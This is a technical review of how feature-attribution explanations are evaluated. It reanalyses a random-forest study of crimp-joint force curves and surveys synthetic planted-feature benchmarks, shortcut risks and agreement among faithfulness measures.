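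| Phases replaced | Zero or random value | Columns removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.948 | 0.954 |
| 2 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| 4 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.929 | 0.944 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.858 | 0.833 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.951 | 0.944 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.806 | 0.790 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 0.904 | 0.917 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 0.769 | 0.775 |
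| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.769 | 0.796 |

Replacing phase 3 alone lowers accuracy by 0.098, while replacing any other single phase lowers it by at most 0.011. A forest given only phase 3 still reaches an accuracy of at least 0.904. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that these results match the SHAP analysis and that the highlighted phases significantly affect the classifier's decisions.

### Why zero and "random" agree

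The researchers observe that the choice of replacement hardly affected the results, but this isn't evidence of robustness when the forest is retrained. A tree learns by dividing the training curves into those above and those below a threshold at one time point. If every curve has the same value at point 210, no threshold there can divide them, whether that value is 0 or 0.37. The researchers used the Python library scikit-learn, which never splits on a time point if its largest and smallest values across the curves are practically equal (see Debian's *_splitter.pyx*). Two forests retrained with different constants but the same random seed would therefore be identical.

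The study describes the second replacement only as random. If the researchers had drawn a new number for every curve, some trees would have split on the noise, and the accuracies probably would not have matched to three decimal places in all 14 cases. I infer that they probably drew a single number, or one for each time point, and used it in every curve. In that case, only 28 of the 42 models would be distinct.

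Replacing segments with zeros and removing them leave a forest with exactly the same information. The results differ partly because of chance in the training and partly because of how the forest selects columns. By default, each split considers 22 randomly chosen columns out of 500, and constant columns still count toward the 22. When only phase 1 is left and the rest is zeros, about three of the 22 are usable. After removal, the forest considers eight columns at each split, all of them usable.

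These differences still show how much accuracy can vary when the information stays the same. The largest occurs when only phase 1 is left, where accuracy ranges from 0.769 to 0.796, a difference of nine test curves. The original forest's accuracy also varied from 0.934 to 0.976 over the five parts of the training data used for cross-validation. Replacing phase 4 alone lowers accuracy by 0.005, or two curves, which is too small to show whether the phase is useless or moderately useful.

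### Phase 3 and the question of length

The result for phase 3 is much stronger, at 32 curves. But phase 3 has 195 points, while phases 1 and 2 have 75 each, and Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the unequal lengths may have influenced the test. They ran no control of equal length. They could not have replaced an unbroken run of 195 points elsewhere in the curve, because only 150 points come before phase 3 and 155 come after it.

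Their results include a partial substitute. Phases 1 and 4 together have 230 points, as do phases 2 and 4. Replacing either pair with zeros reduces the number of correctly classified curves by three or four, compared with 32 for the 195 points of phase 3. Replacing phases 1, 2 and 4 together, 305 points in total, reduces it by 18. So length alone doesn't explain why phase 3 matters most.

This is good evidence for the top of the SHAP ranking, even though the test retrained the forest. The retrained forests were less accurate than the original without phase 3, so the original probably used something in that phase. The test doesn't show which part of the phase the original used, or whether it used the phase for both faults. The study reports only overall accuracy for the retrained forests. The test set probably contains about 60 curves with crimped insulation and about 100 with missing strands,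 so either class alone could account for all 32 extra errors.

### Phases 3 and 4 together

Replacing both phases 3 and 4 with zeros lowers accuracy by 0.153, while replacing them separately lowers it by 0.098 and 0.005. The interaction excess is therefore 0.050, or 16 curves. When the columns are removed instead, the excess is 21 curves. No other pair has an excess above four curves with zeros or seven with removal.

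Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this drop happens because the peak and the slope of the curve are completely gone, and they note that these are the two longest phases. Phase 4 can also be seen as a partial backup for phase 3. Springback begins when the tool reaches its lowest point, close to the peak, so the peak force can nearly be read from the first few values of phase 4. Those values add little when the forest still has phase 3, but without phase 3, the forest can use them to estimate the peak.

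The pattern recurs in the other combinations. The table shows how many more test curves a forest misclassifies when phase 4 goes as well:

| Phases already missing | Extra errors, zeros | Extra errors, columns removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 18 | 23 |
| 1 and 3 | 29 | 19 |
| 2 and 3 | 28 | 20 |

Removing phase 4 adds at most nine errors when phase 3 is present, but between 18 and 29 when phase 3 has also been removed. The rows are not independent, because all the forests are tested on the same 324 curves, but a difference this consistent is unlikely to be an accident of training. It is also unlikely to come from sampling error in the test set. When the removed phases are replaced with zeros, the forest without phase 3 makes 45 errors and the one without phases 3 and 4 makes 63. A paired test finds this difference significant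 at the 5% level if both forests misclassify at least 12 of the same curves, and they probably share many more errors than that because both lack phase 3.

Phases 1 and 2 can also partly make up for the loss of phase 3. Once phase 3 has been replaced, replacing phases 1 and 2 as well makes the forest classify 21 fewer curves correctly with zeros and 27 fewer with removal. Replacing phase 4 instead has about the same effect, and it is about as long (155 points, compared with 150 for phases 1 and 2 together). Information about the faults seems to be spread over the whole curve, and a forest can use what remains to make up for much of what is lost in one place.

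### Shapley values of accuracy

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) explains that a segment's Shapley value is a weighted average of its losses over every combination of other missing segments. Phase 4 has eight such losses. Seven are in the table above, and the eighth is the loss when phase 4 is the only phase left.

That last case needs an accuracy for a classifier with no phases at all. The best such a classifier can do on this test set is to call every joint sound, which is right for 161 of the 324 curves, or 0.497. With phase 4 alone and zeros elsewhere, the forest is right for 258, so losing phase 4 as well costs 97. The weights are 1/4 when no other phase or every other phase is missing, and 1/12 for each of the six cases in between:

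2/4 + (−1 + 2 + 18)/12 + (8 + 29 + 28)/12 + 97/4 = 31.75 curves.

Dividing by 324 gives 0.098. The same calculation for the other phases, and for the results with the columns removed, gives the following values:

| Phase | Loss when replaced alone, zeros | Shapley value, zeros | Shapley value, columns removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.085 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.084 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.202 |
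| 4 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.091 |

Phase 3 is still clearly first, but phase 4, which the study judged irrelevant, comes second with zeros and ties with phase 1 after removal. Its lead over phase 1 with zeros is only about four curves, so its exact place is uncertain, but it does at least as well as phases 1 and 2 in both versions. Using a starting accuracy other than 0.497 wouldn't change the ranking, because it would shift all four values by the same amount.

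The order of replacement also affects the degradation score. SHAP's totals for missing strands rank the phases 3, 2, 1, 4. Scoring that order with the retrained accuracies over the first three replacements gives 0.099. The order 3, 4, 1, 2 scores 0.117, the highest of all 24 orders. So a tester using this score on the study's data would have preferred an attribution that ranked phase 4 second.

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, recommend this kind of calculation, with a new model fitted for each set of features, because it divides the credit between very similar features. When there are too many sets to fit them all, they fit models for a random sample of sets and derive confidence intervals. With only four phases, sampling is unnecessary, but an interval would require results for individual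 curves, which the crimping study doesn't report.

The values in the table come from retrained forests, so they describe the data and don't show that SHAP was wrong about the original forest. Phase 4 receives 7% of the total SHAP attribution for missing strands and 9% for crimped insulation, but 21% of the gain in accuracy. Both results can be correct if the original forest relied mostly on phase 3. The small loss from replacing phase 4 alone doesn't confirm SHAP's low score either, because a retrained forest can use phase 3 instead, even if the original forest relied on phase 4.

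Phase length also affects the ranking. Per point, the Shapley values with zeros are about 0.0011 for phases 1 and 2, 0.0010 for phase 3 and 0.0006 for phase 4. Phase 4 is then last, as in SHAP's averages, but phase 3 is no longer first. The study predicted the effect of replacing whole phases from attributions averaged over points, but it should have used each phase's total.

### Two experts and an unexpected result

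Hofmann and colleagues also showed labelled curves to two process experts and asked which phases most clearly indicate each fault. The experts rated every phase from 0 (no influence) to 3 (significant influence):

| Phase | Missing strands: expert 1 | Expert 2 | Crimped insulation: expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

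For missing strands, both experts chose phase 3, which matches SHAP's totals but not its averages. For crimped insulation, the second expert considered phase 2 more important than phase 3, but SHAP's total for phase 3 is almost eight times its total for phase 2. On the example curve for this fault, the display highlighted phase 3 most, then phase 4, and phase 1 slightly. Hofmann and colleagues still describe the overall result as agreement, and point out that the transition between phases 2 and 3 could belong to either.

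The dataset paper supports them on that point. Hofmann and colleagues report there that curves with crimped insulation become noticeably steeper from about point 150. The boundary runs exactly there, and moving it by a few points might shift much of the credit from one phase to the other. In any case, the experts' ratings measure only how plausible the explanation is.

Both experts rated phases 1 and 4 as unaffected by either fault, but a forest retrained on phase 1 alone has an accuracy of at least 0.769, and one retrained on phase 4 alone has at least 0.778. Classifying every curve as sound would give 0.497, so those phases must contain something that differs between the classes in these recordings.

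The faults may have subtle effects that the experts don't see, and the elastic recoil in phase 4 could well depend on the amount of copper. But the rescaling of the forces could also be responsible. The study's description suggests that the researchers scaled each curve by its own lowest and highest force. If so, a joint with a lower peak would have slightly higher values everywhere else after scaling, and differences in phase 3 would affect the values in every phase. The peak would also be 1 in every curve, which would weaken the explanation that the forest does worse because it loses the peak value. However, the scikit-learn function they cite scales each time point across all curves by default, which would not have this effect.

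Drift between recording batches is another possible cause. The researchers recorded each class in separate batches, for example 50 sound joints and then 100 with crimped insulation. If the sensor or the tool drifted slightly between batches, a forest could partly recognise the class by the drift. The random split would hide this, because it puts curves from the same batch in both the training and the test set. Hofmann and colleagues stress in the dataset paper that they kept the material, the procedure and the laboratory conditions constant, and nothing in either paper shows that drift occurred. Drift would matter to a factory, however, because a classifier that had learned it would fail on the next day's production.

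### Runs that would settle the doubts

The curves and their labels are public, so anyone can repeat the study with changes. The most useful run would test the original forest on the altered test curves without retraining it. This would also be one of the quickest, since all 16 combinations take only 5,184 predictions. The replacement segments should come from real curves of the same wire thickness. Segments from sound joints should go into faulty curves and vice versa, with swaps within each class as a control. If replacing phase 4 has little effect even when phase 3 is also replaced, the original forest made little use of phase 4, and SHAP was right to give it a low score. If the effect is large once phase 3 is replaced, the forest uses phase 4 as a backup.

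The results for the retrained forests need error bars. Training each forest 20 times, with different random seeds and data splits, would show whether phase 4 really ranks above phases 1 and 2. Reporting errors by class would show whether phase 3 matters for both faults, and reporting them by wire thickness would show whether the apparent trend with the number of missing strands is real. Drawing a separate random replacement for each curve would make the third version of the test valid.

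To control for segment length, the tester could divide the curve into 20 windows of 25 points and compare groups of equal size, such as the three windows that make up phase 2 and three adjacent windows from phase 3. The tester could also shift all the boundaries by 12 points and repeat the run to see how much of the credit for crimped insulation depends on the cut at point 150.

Training on the unscaled forces, which the dataset includes, would show whether phases 1 and 4 remain informative without the rescaling. Drift is harder to rule out because the dataset doesn't label the recording sessions. If the identification numbers follow the order of recording, a tester could reconstruct the batches and keep whole batches out of the training data. The dataset also contains about 820 sound joints that the study didn't use. If the original forest rejected a much higher share of these than the 4%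 it rejected among sound joints in the test set, it had probably learned something about the recordings unrelated to the faults.

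## How the test's verdicts compare with known answers

Nobody knows which phases the original crimp forest relied on, so the crimping study can't show whether the selectivity test judged the forest's attributions correctly. To get cases with a known answer, researchers build artificial series and choose what distinguishes the classes. A typical series is random noise with a bump or a wave added to part of it, and the software records which time points contain the addition. A good attribution should give those points the highest scores.

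This assumes, as *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) explains, that the planted feature is the only difference between the classes, so a model that classifies accurately probably relies on it. The assumption fails if the generator accidentally creates a second difference, because the model may learn that one instead. Even when the assumption holds, the model may need only part of the feature.

Suppose the feature is a raised level lasting 60 points in a series of 150, and a classifier recognises it from the ten points at its two edges. A faithful attribution puts those ten points first and orders the rest more or less at random. Replacing the ten points destroys the prediction, so the attribution does very well on the selectivity test. It does much worse on a score for location. A common one goes down the ranking and plots precision (the share of points so far that lie in the planted window) against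 recall (the share of the window found so far). The area under this curve, AUC-PR, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.4 for a random one, because the window fills 40% of the series. Rescaling makes chance equal to zero:

AUC-PR′ = (AUC-PR − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4).

The faithful attribution has an area of about 0.57, so its location score is only 0.28.

### Eight datasets with planted features

Baer and colleagues had found that, on real data, the test often responds to one class and hardly to another. To find out why, they built eight synthetic datasets for *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions*. Each series has 150 points of random noise plus one feature at a random position: a raised level, a smooth pulse, a sine wave or a ramp. Within each dataset, both classes contain the same shape. In four datasets it is twice as tall in class 1 as in class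 0, and in the other four it is twice as long (60 points instead of 30).

They trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each dataset. Accuracy was at least 0.90 except for InceptionTime on pulses of different heights, where it was 0.72. They then explained 300 test series with plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, and computed the location score and the degradation score, using zeros and Gaussian noise as replacements.

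Averaged over networks and attribution methods, the location score was higher for class 1 than for class 0 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. The rank correlation between the two scores for each series, averaged by dataset and class, ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. An attribution that located the feature well was therefore only slightly more likely to do well on the test, and in some cases slightly less likely.

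Those averages combine two networks that behaved differently. These are the results for sine waves of different heights, averaged over the three attribution methods and, for the degradation score, both replacements:

| Network | Class | Location score | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Low wave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ResNet | High wave | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| InceptionTime | Low wave | 0.20 | 0.37 |
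| InceptionTime | High wave | 0.63 | 0.43 |

For the waves, the two scores contradict each other only on the ResNet, since both favour the high wave on InceptionTime. The same is true of the ramps, but for pulses the scores contradict each other on both networks. The ResNet's degradation score was higher for the low feature in all 18 comparisons (three shapes, three attribution methods and two replacements). InceptionTime's was higher for the low feature in 7 of 18, five of them for pulses.

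### Is the test wrong, or is the known answer?

Baer and colleagues question the common assumption that a model's sensitivity to replacement is a reasonable proxy for how well an attribution locates the feature. One could go further and conclude that the test gives wrong verdicts, or one could conclude that locating a feature and finding what a model relies on are different tasks, so there is no reason to expect the same answer.

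Some of the disagreements clearly fit the second reading. When InceptionTime classified ramps of different heights and the replacement value was zero, the degradation score averaged 0.59 for the high ramp and 0.07 for the low one. Flattening part of a high ramp makes it look like a low one, so the prediction changes, but flattening part of a low ramp only makes it lower, so the prediction stays the same. The attributions had located the low ramp fairly well (0.34), but the prediction would have changed little however its points were ranked.

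The planted answer may also be incomplete. The researchers standardised the series before training, apparently each one separately. A sine wave of height 1 over 60 of the 150 points raises the variance from 1 to 1.2, and a wave of height 2 raises it to 1.8. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the standard deviation of the background noise from 1 to 0.91 in one class and 0.75 in the other. A classifier that could tell the background from the wave would identify the class from the background alone more than nine times in ten. If the ResNet learned to do this, a faithful attribution would highlight points outside the window and score lower for location. Baer's later paper warns of this kind of shortcut, a systematic difference in signal statistics between the classes. Training a classifier on the background alone would reveal the shortcut, because without one the accuracy should be no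 better than chance.

In the datasets where the feature differs in length, the researchers replaced 30 points in series with the short feature and 60 in series with the long one. Degradation scores depend on how much of the series the tester replaces, so part of the difference between the classes may come from this choice.

None of this shows that the test's verdicts are right. The ResNet's scores could come from a shortcut or from replacement values that happen to resemble one of the classes, and the experiment can't distinguish the two because nobody knows what the ResNet used to classify the series. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that planted labels may not match a model's reasoning, and that only perfect knowledge of the model would provide correct ones.

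### A model that uses the decoy

A forecasting study from July 2026, *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to that knowledge. It presents a network that produces its own explanation. One part of the network selects a small share of the input's patches. The part that makes the forecast receives only those patches and each variable's level, scale and daily cycle. The list of selected patches is therefore a faithful explanation almost by construction.

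The researchers first ran a deletion test on real data, which required decisions such as how many points to replace and what to put in their place. They replaced each deleted value with the one their own network assumes for a closed patch. This choice is sensible but also suits their method. They acknowledge that tests of this kind depend on "protocol judgment calls", so they added artificial data with planted causes, where the score needs no replacement.

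In the simplest version, a six-step pulse in a window of 96 steps affects the next 24 steps. A harder version adds a decoy, a weaker and noisier copy of the pulse elsewhere in the same variable. The decoy also helps to predict the future, but less well, and the researchers don't count it as a correct answer. In the third version the cause is a 24-step ramp. The table shows the chance that a point inside the planted cause outranks a point outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

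| Explanation | Pulse | Pulse with decoy | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own mask | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
| Occlusion | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 |
| PatchDecomp | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 |

Occlusion and integrated gradients explain the new network, while PatchDecomp is a rival forecaster whose output is an exact sum of contributions from patches of the input. Zheng and colleagues explain that PatchDecomp's score falls when the decoy appears because it uses the decoy. Marking the decoy therefore explains PatchDecomp correctly, but it counts as an error.

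Their own network provides the best evidence for the second reading. With a weaker penalty on reading the input, it learned to open the patches containing the decoy, and its mask's score fell to between 0.09 and 0.36, far below chance. The mask was still an accurate record of which patches the forecast used, so an explanation that is faithful almost by design failed badly on location.

Every method scores low on the ramp, which the researchers attribute to the label. The label covers all 24 points of the ramp, but the future depends on how far the ramp rises, and a model can work that out from a few points. The edges of the raised level have the same problem.

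The results for PatchDecomp also show how much a deletion test and a planted answer can disagree. PatchDecomp located the simple pulse almost as well as the new network's mask did, but its deletion score was below zero on two of the three real datasets. These results don't directly contradict each other, because they come from different data and different trained models.

### Ready-made benchmarks

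Most research groups write their own generators for artificial data, which makes results hard to compare. Two software packages are meant to fix this. *XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023) provides trained networks and 120 artificial datasets, 60 with one variable and 60 with several. Each series is 50 steps long. The planted region ranges from under 5% of the time steps, as in anomaly detection, to boxes covering over 30%. Its values are raised by a constant in one class and lowered in the other.

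XTSC-Bench scores location and faithfulness separately. It measures faithfulness with the random-subset correlation, which compares summed attributions with changes in the model's output. Höllig and colleagues draw the replacement values from the process that generated the background. This removes much of the uncertainty about replacement values, but it is rarely possible with real data.

Eleven explainers were tested on networks with an accuracy above 90%. Location scores were lower on series with several variables than on series with one. Most explainers had similar faithfulness scores. No explainer consistently beat the simple baselines, plain gradients and occlusion.

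Baer's xaitimesynth, released in March 2026, lets users create their own data by combining a background, such as noise or a random walk, with a feature for each class. It records where the feature is in each series and offers eight ways to score an attribution against that location, including the area under the precision-recall curve. It doesn't include any replacement tests, so a tester who wants to compare these scores with the selectivity test's verdicts has to get that test elsewhere.

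### Optimising for the test

A different way to examine a measure is to optimise for it directly and see whether anything else improves. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, did this for image classifiers in October 2026. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels of any image for a frozen classifier. At each training step:

1. The second network ranks the pixels of an image.
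2. The software picks a random number *k*, keeps the top *k* pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, a blurred version of the image or noise.
3. The frozen classifier processes the result.
4. The second network adjusts its ranking to raise the probability of the class originally predicted.

Because *k* is random, training raises the whole insertion curve, not just one point on it. A hard cut-off at *k* has no useful gradient, so the software uses a smooth approximation to calculate the adjustments.

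The score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, with blur for insertion and zeros for deletion, on 1,000 photographs:

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt, an earlier method of the same kind) |
| ViT, a transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16. The gains are modest for a method trained on the measure itself. Its lead over the runner-up on ResNet50 and ViT was not significant at the study's threshold of 0.001, and five repeat runs on ResNet50 scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the main reported score. Møller and colleagues suspect that Ra-NEM sometimes scores lower than competing methods because it predicts a ranking in one pass, while most of them work on each image individually.

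On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM also scored highest when the same replacement was used for both insertion and deletion. It scored 0.466 with zeros, 0.429 with noise and 0.261 with blur, while RISE scored 0.267, 0.266 and 0.198. This is weak evidence of generality, because Ra-NEM was trained with all three replacements. Stronger evidence comes from a version trained only with noise. It scored 0.465 on the standard measure, which uses zeros and blur, and the version trained with all three scored 0.468. So on this classifier, the method had not simply adapted to particular replacement values.

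The explanations improved in some other respects. Replacing pixels in Ra-NEM's order changed ResNet50's prediction after 17% of the image had been replaced, compared with 24% for RISE, although this measure closely resembles the deletion test. Averaged over the classifiers, Ra-NEM's rankings changed least when the researchers added slight noise to the image. The rankings changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the classifier's parameters, as they should if they depend on what the classifier has learned. Most of the other methods passed that check too. Ra-NEM was roughly 3,000 times as fast as RISE.

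Nobody has tested Ra-NEM on planted answers, so it remains unknown whether its rankings identify what the classifiers use in an intact image. On a photograph of a hammer, Ra-NEM highlighted the shaft and the outline of the head, and Møller and colleagues conclude that the classifier doesn't need most of the head. But a mask that traces a hammer on a black background is itself hammer-shaped, whatever pixels it contains, and the classifier may be responding to that shape. Training rewards any selection that keeps the probability high, including one that works this way. InteDisUX carries a similar risk because it chose its segments with the same faithfulness score that was later used to evaluate them. A fair test would train the method on one measure and evaluate it on series with planted answers.

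### Do the measures agree with each other?

Without a known answer, a tester could trust a verdict more if several measures of faithfulness agreed on it. Hedström and colleagues give a small example in which two measures disagree. They ranked three explanations of the same digit classifier using pixel-flipping and faithfulness correlation, the measure that XTSC-Bench uses. Plain gradients came first on one measure and last on the other.

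Hedström and colleagues developed MetaQuantus to find out which measures are dependable. It first alters the image or the classifier so slightly that the prediction stays the same, and checks whether the measure still gives similar scores and ranks the explanation methods in the same order. Then it makes changes large enough to alter the prediction, and checks whether the scores get clearly worse. It averages the results into an overall score between 0 and 1. On ImageNet, pixel-flipping scored 0.698 and faithfulness correlation scored 0.480.

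On handwritten digits, with six explanation methods, slight changes left only about 30% of the methods at the same rank under pixel-flipping and 19% under faithfulness correlation. A random reshuffle would leave one in six, or 17%. On ImageNet, with three methods, the figures were about 71% and 34%, and a reshuffle would leave 33%. Faithfulness correlation ranked the methods for a single image almost at random. Averages over many images should be steadier, which is another reason not to judge an attribution method by a few examples.

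Hedström and colleagues point out that a reliable measure may still measure the wrong thing, so passing these checks doesn't make a measure valid. Their experiments also cover only images.

Agreement between measures also depends on how similar they are. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, found strong rank correlations among five measures, including faithfulness correlation and areas derived from replacement curves. A sixth measure correlated with these at about 0.5 to 0.65, and two more did not correlate with them at all. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses a less common measure, which turns each explanation into a small predictor and checks how well it reproduces the model's output on new data. When this measure and faithfulness correlation ranked four explanation methods on the same data and model, the average correlation between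 their rankings was 0.452.

Measures that all replace inputs may agree only because they share a bias, as ROAR and ROAD seem to. Disagreement need not mean that any of the measures is faulty. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), they differ in which altered inputs they compare with the original, what they calculate for each comparison and how they combine the results. The paper proves that any two of three such measures can rank the same explanations differently. Some methods also pass a particular measure automatically. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method designed to make its scores add up to the change in the model's output is guaranteed to pass a check that they do.

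*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed a direct way to choose between measures. Its "diagnosticity" is the probability that a measure prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

*D*(*F*) = P(*u* ≻*F* *v* | *u* ≻ *v*),

where *u* ≻ *v* means that *u* really is more faithful than *v*, and *u* ≻*F* *v* means that the measure *F* ranks it higher. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The difficulty is finding pairs whose true order is known. The F-Fidelity experiments made such pairs by adding noise to an explanation, but that shows only whether a measure can detect noise. A trained network on planted data doesn't guarantee the order either, since it may use a shortcut or a decoy. A classifier written by hand does. For a program that raises an alarm whenever either of two spikes is present, the tester knows exactly what the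 decision depends on, and can check how often the selectivity test prefers an attribution that marks both spikes to one that marks a spike and a stretch of noise.
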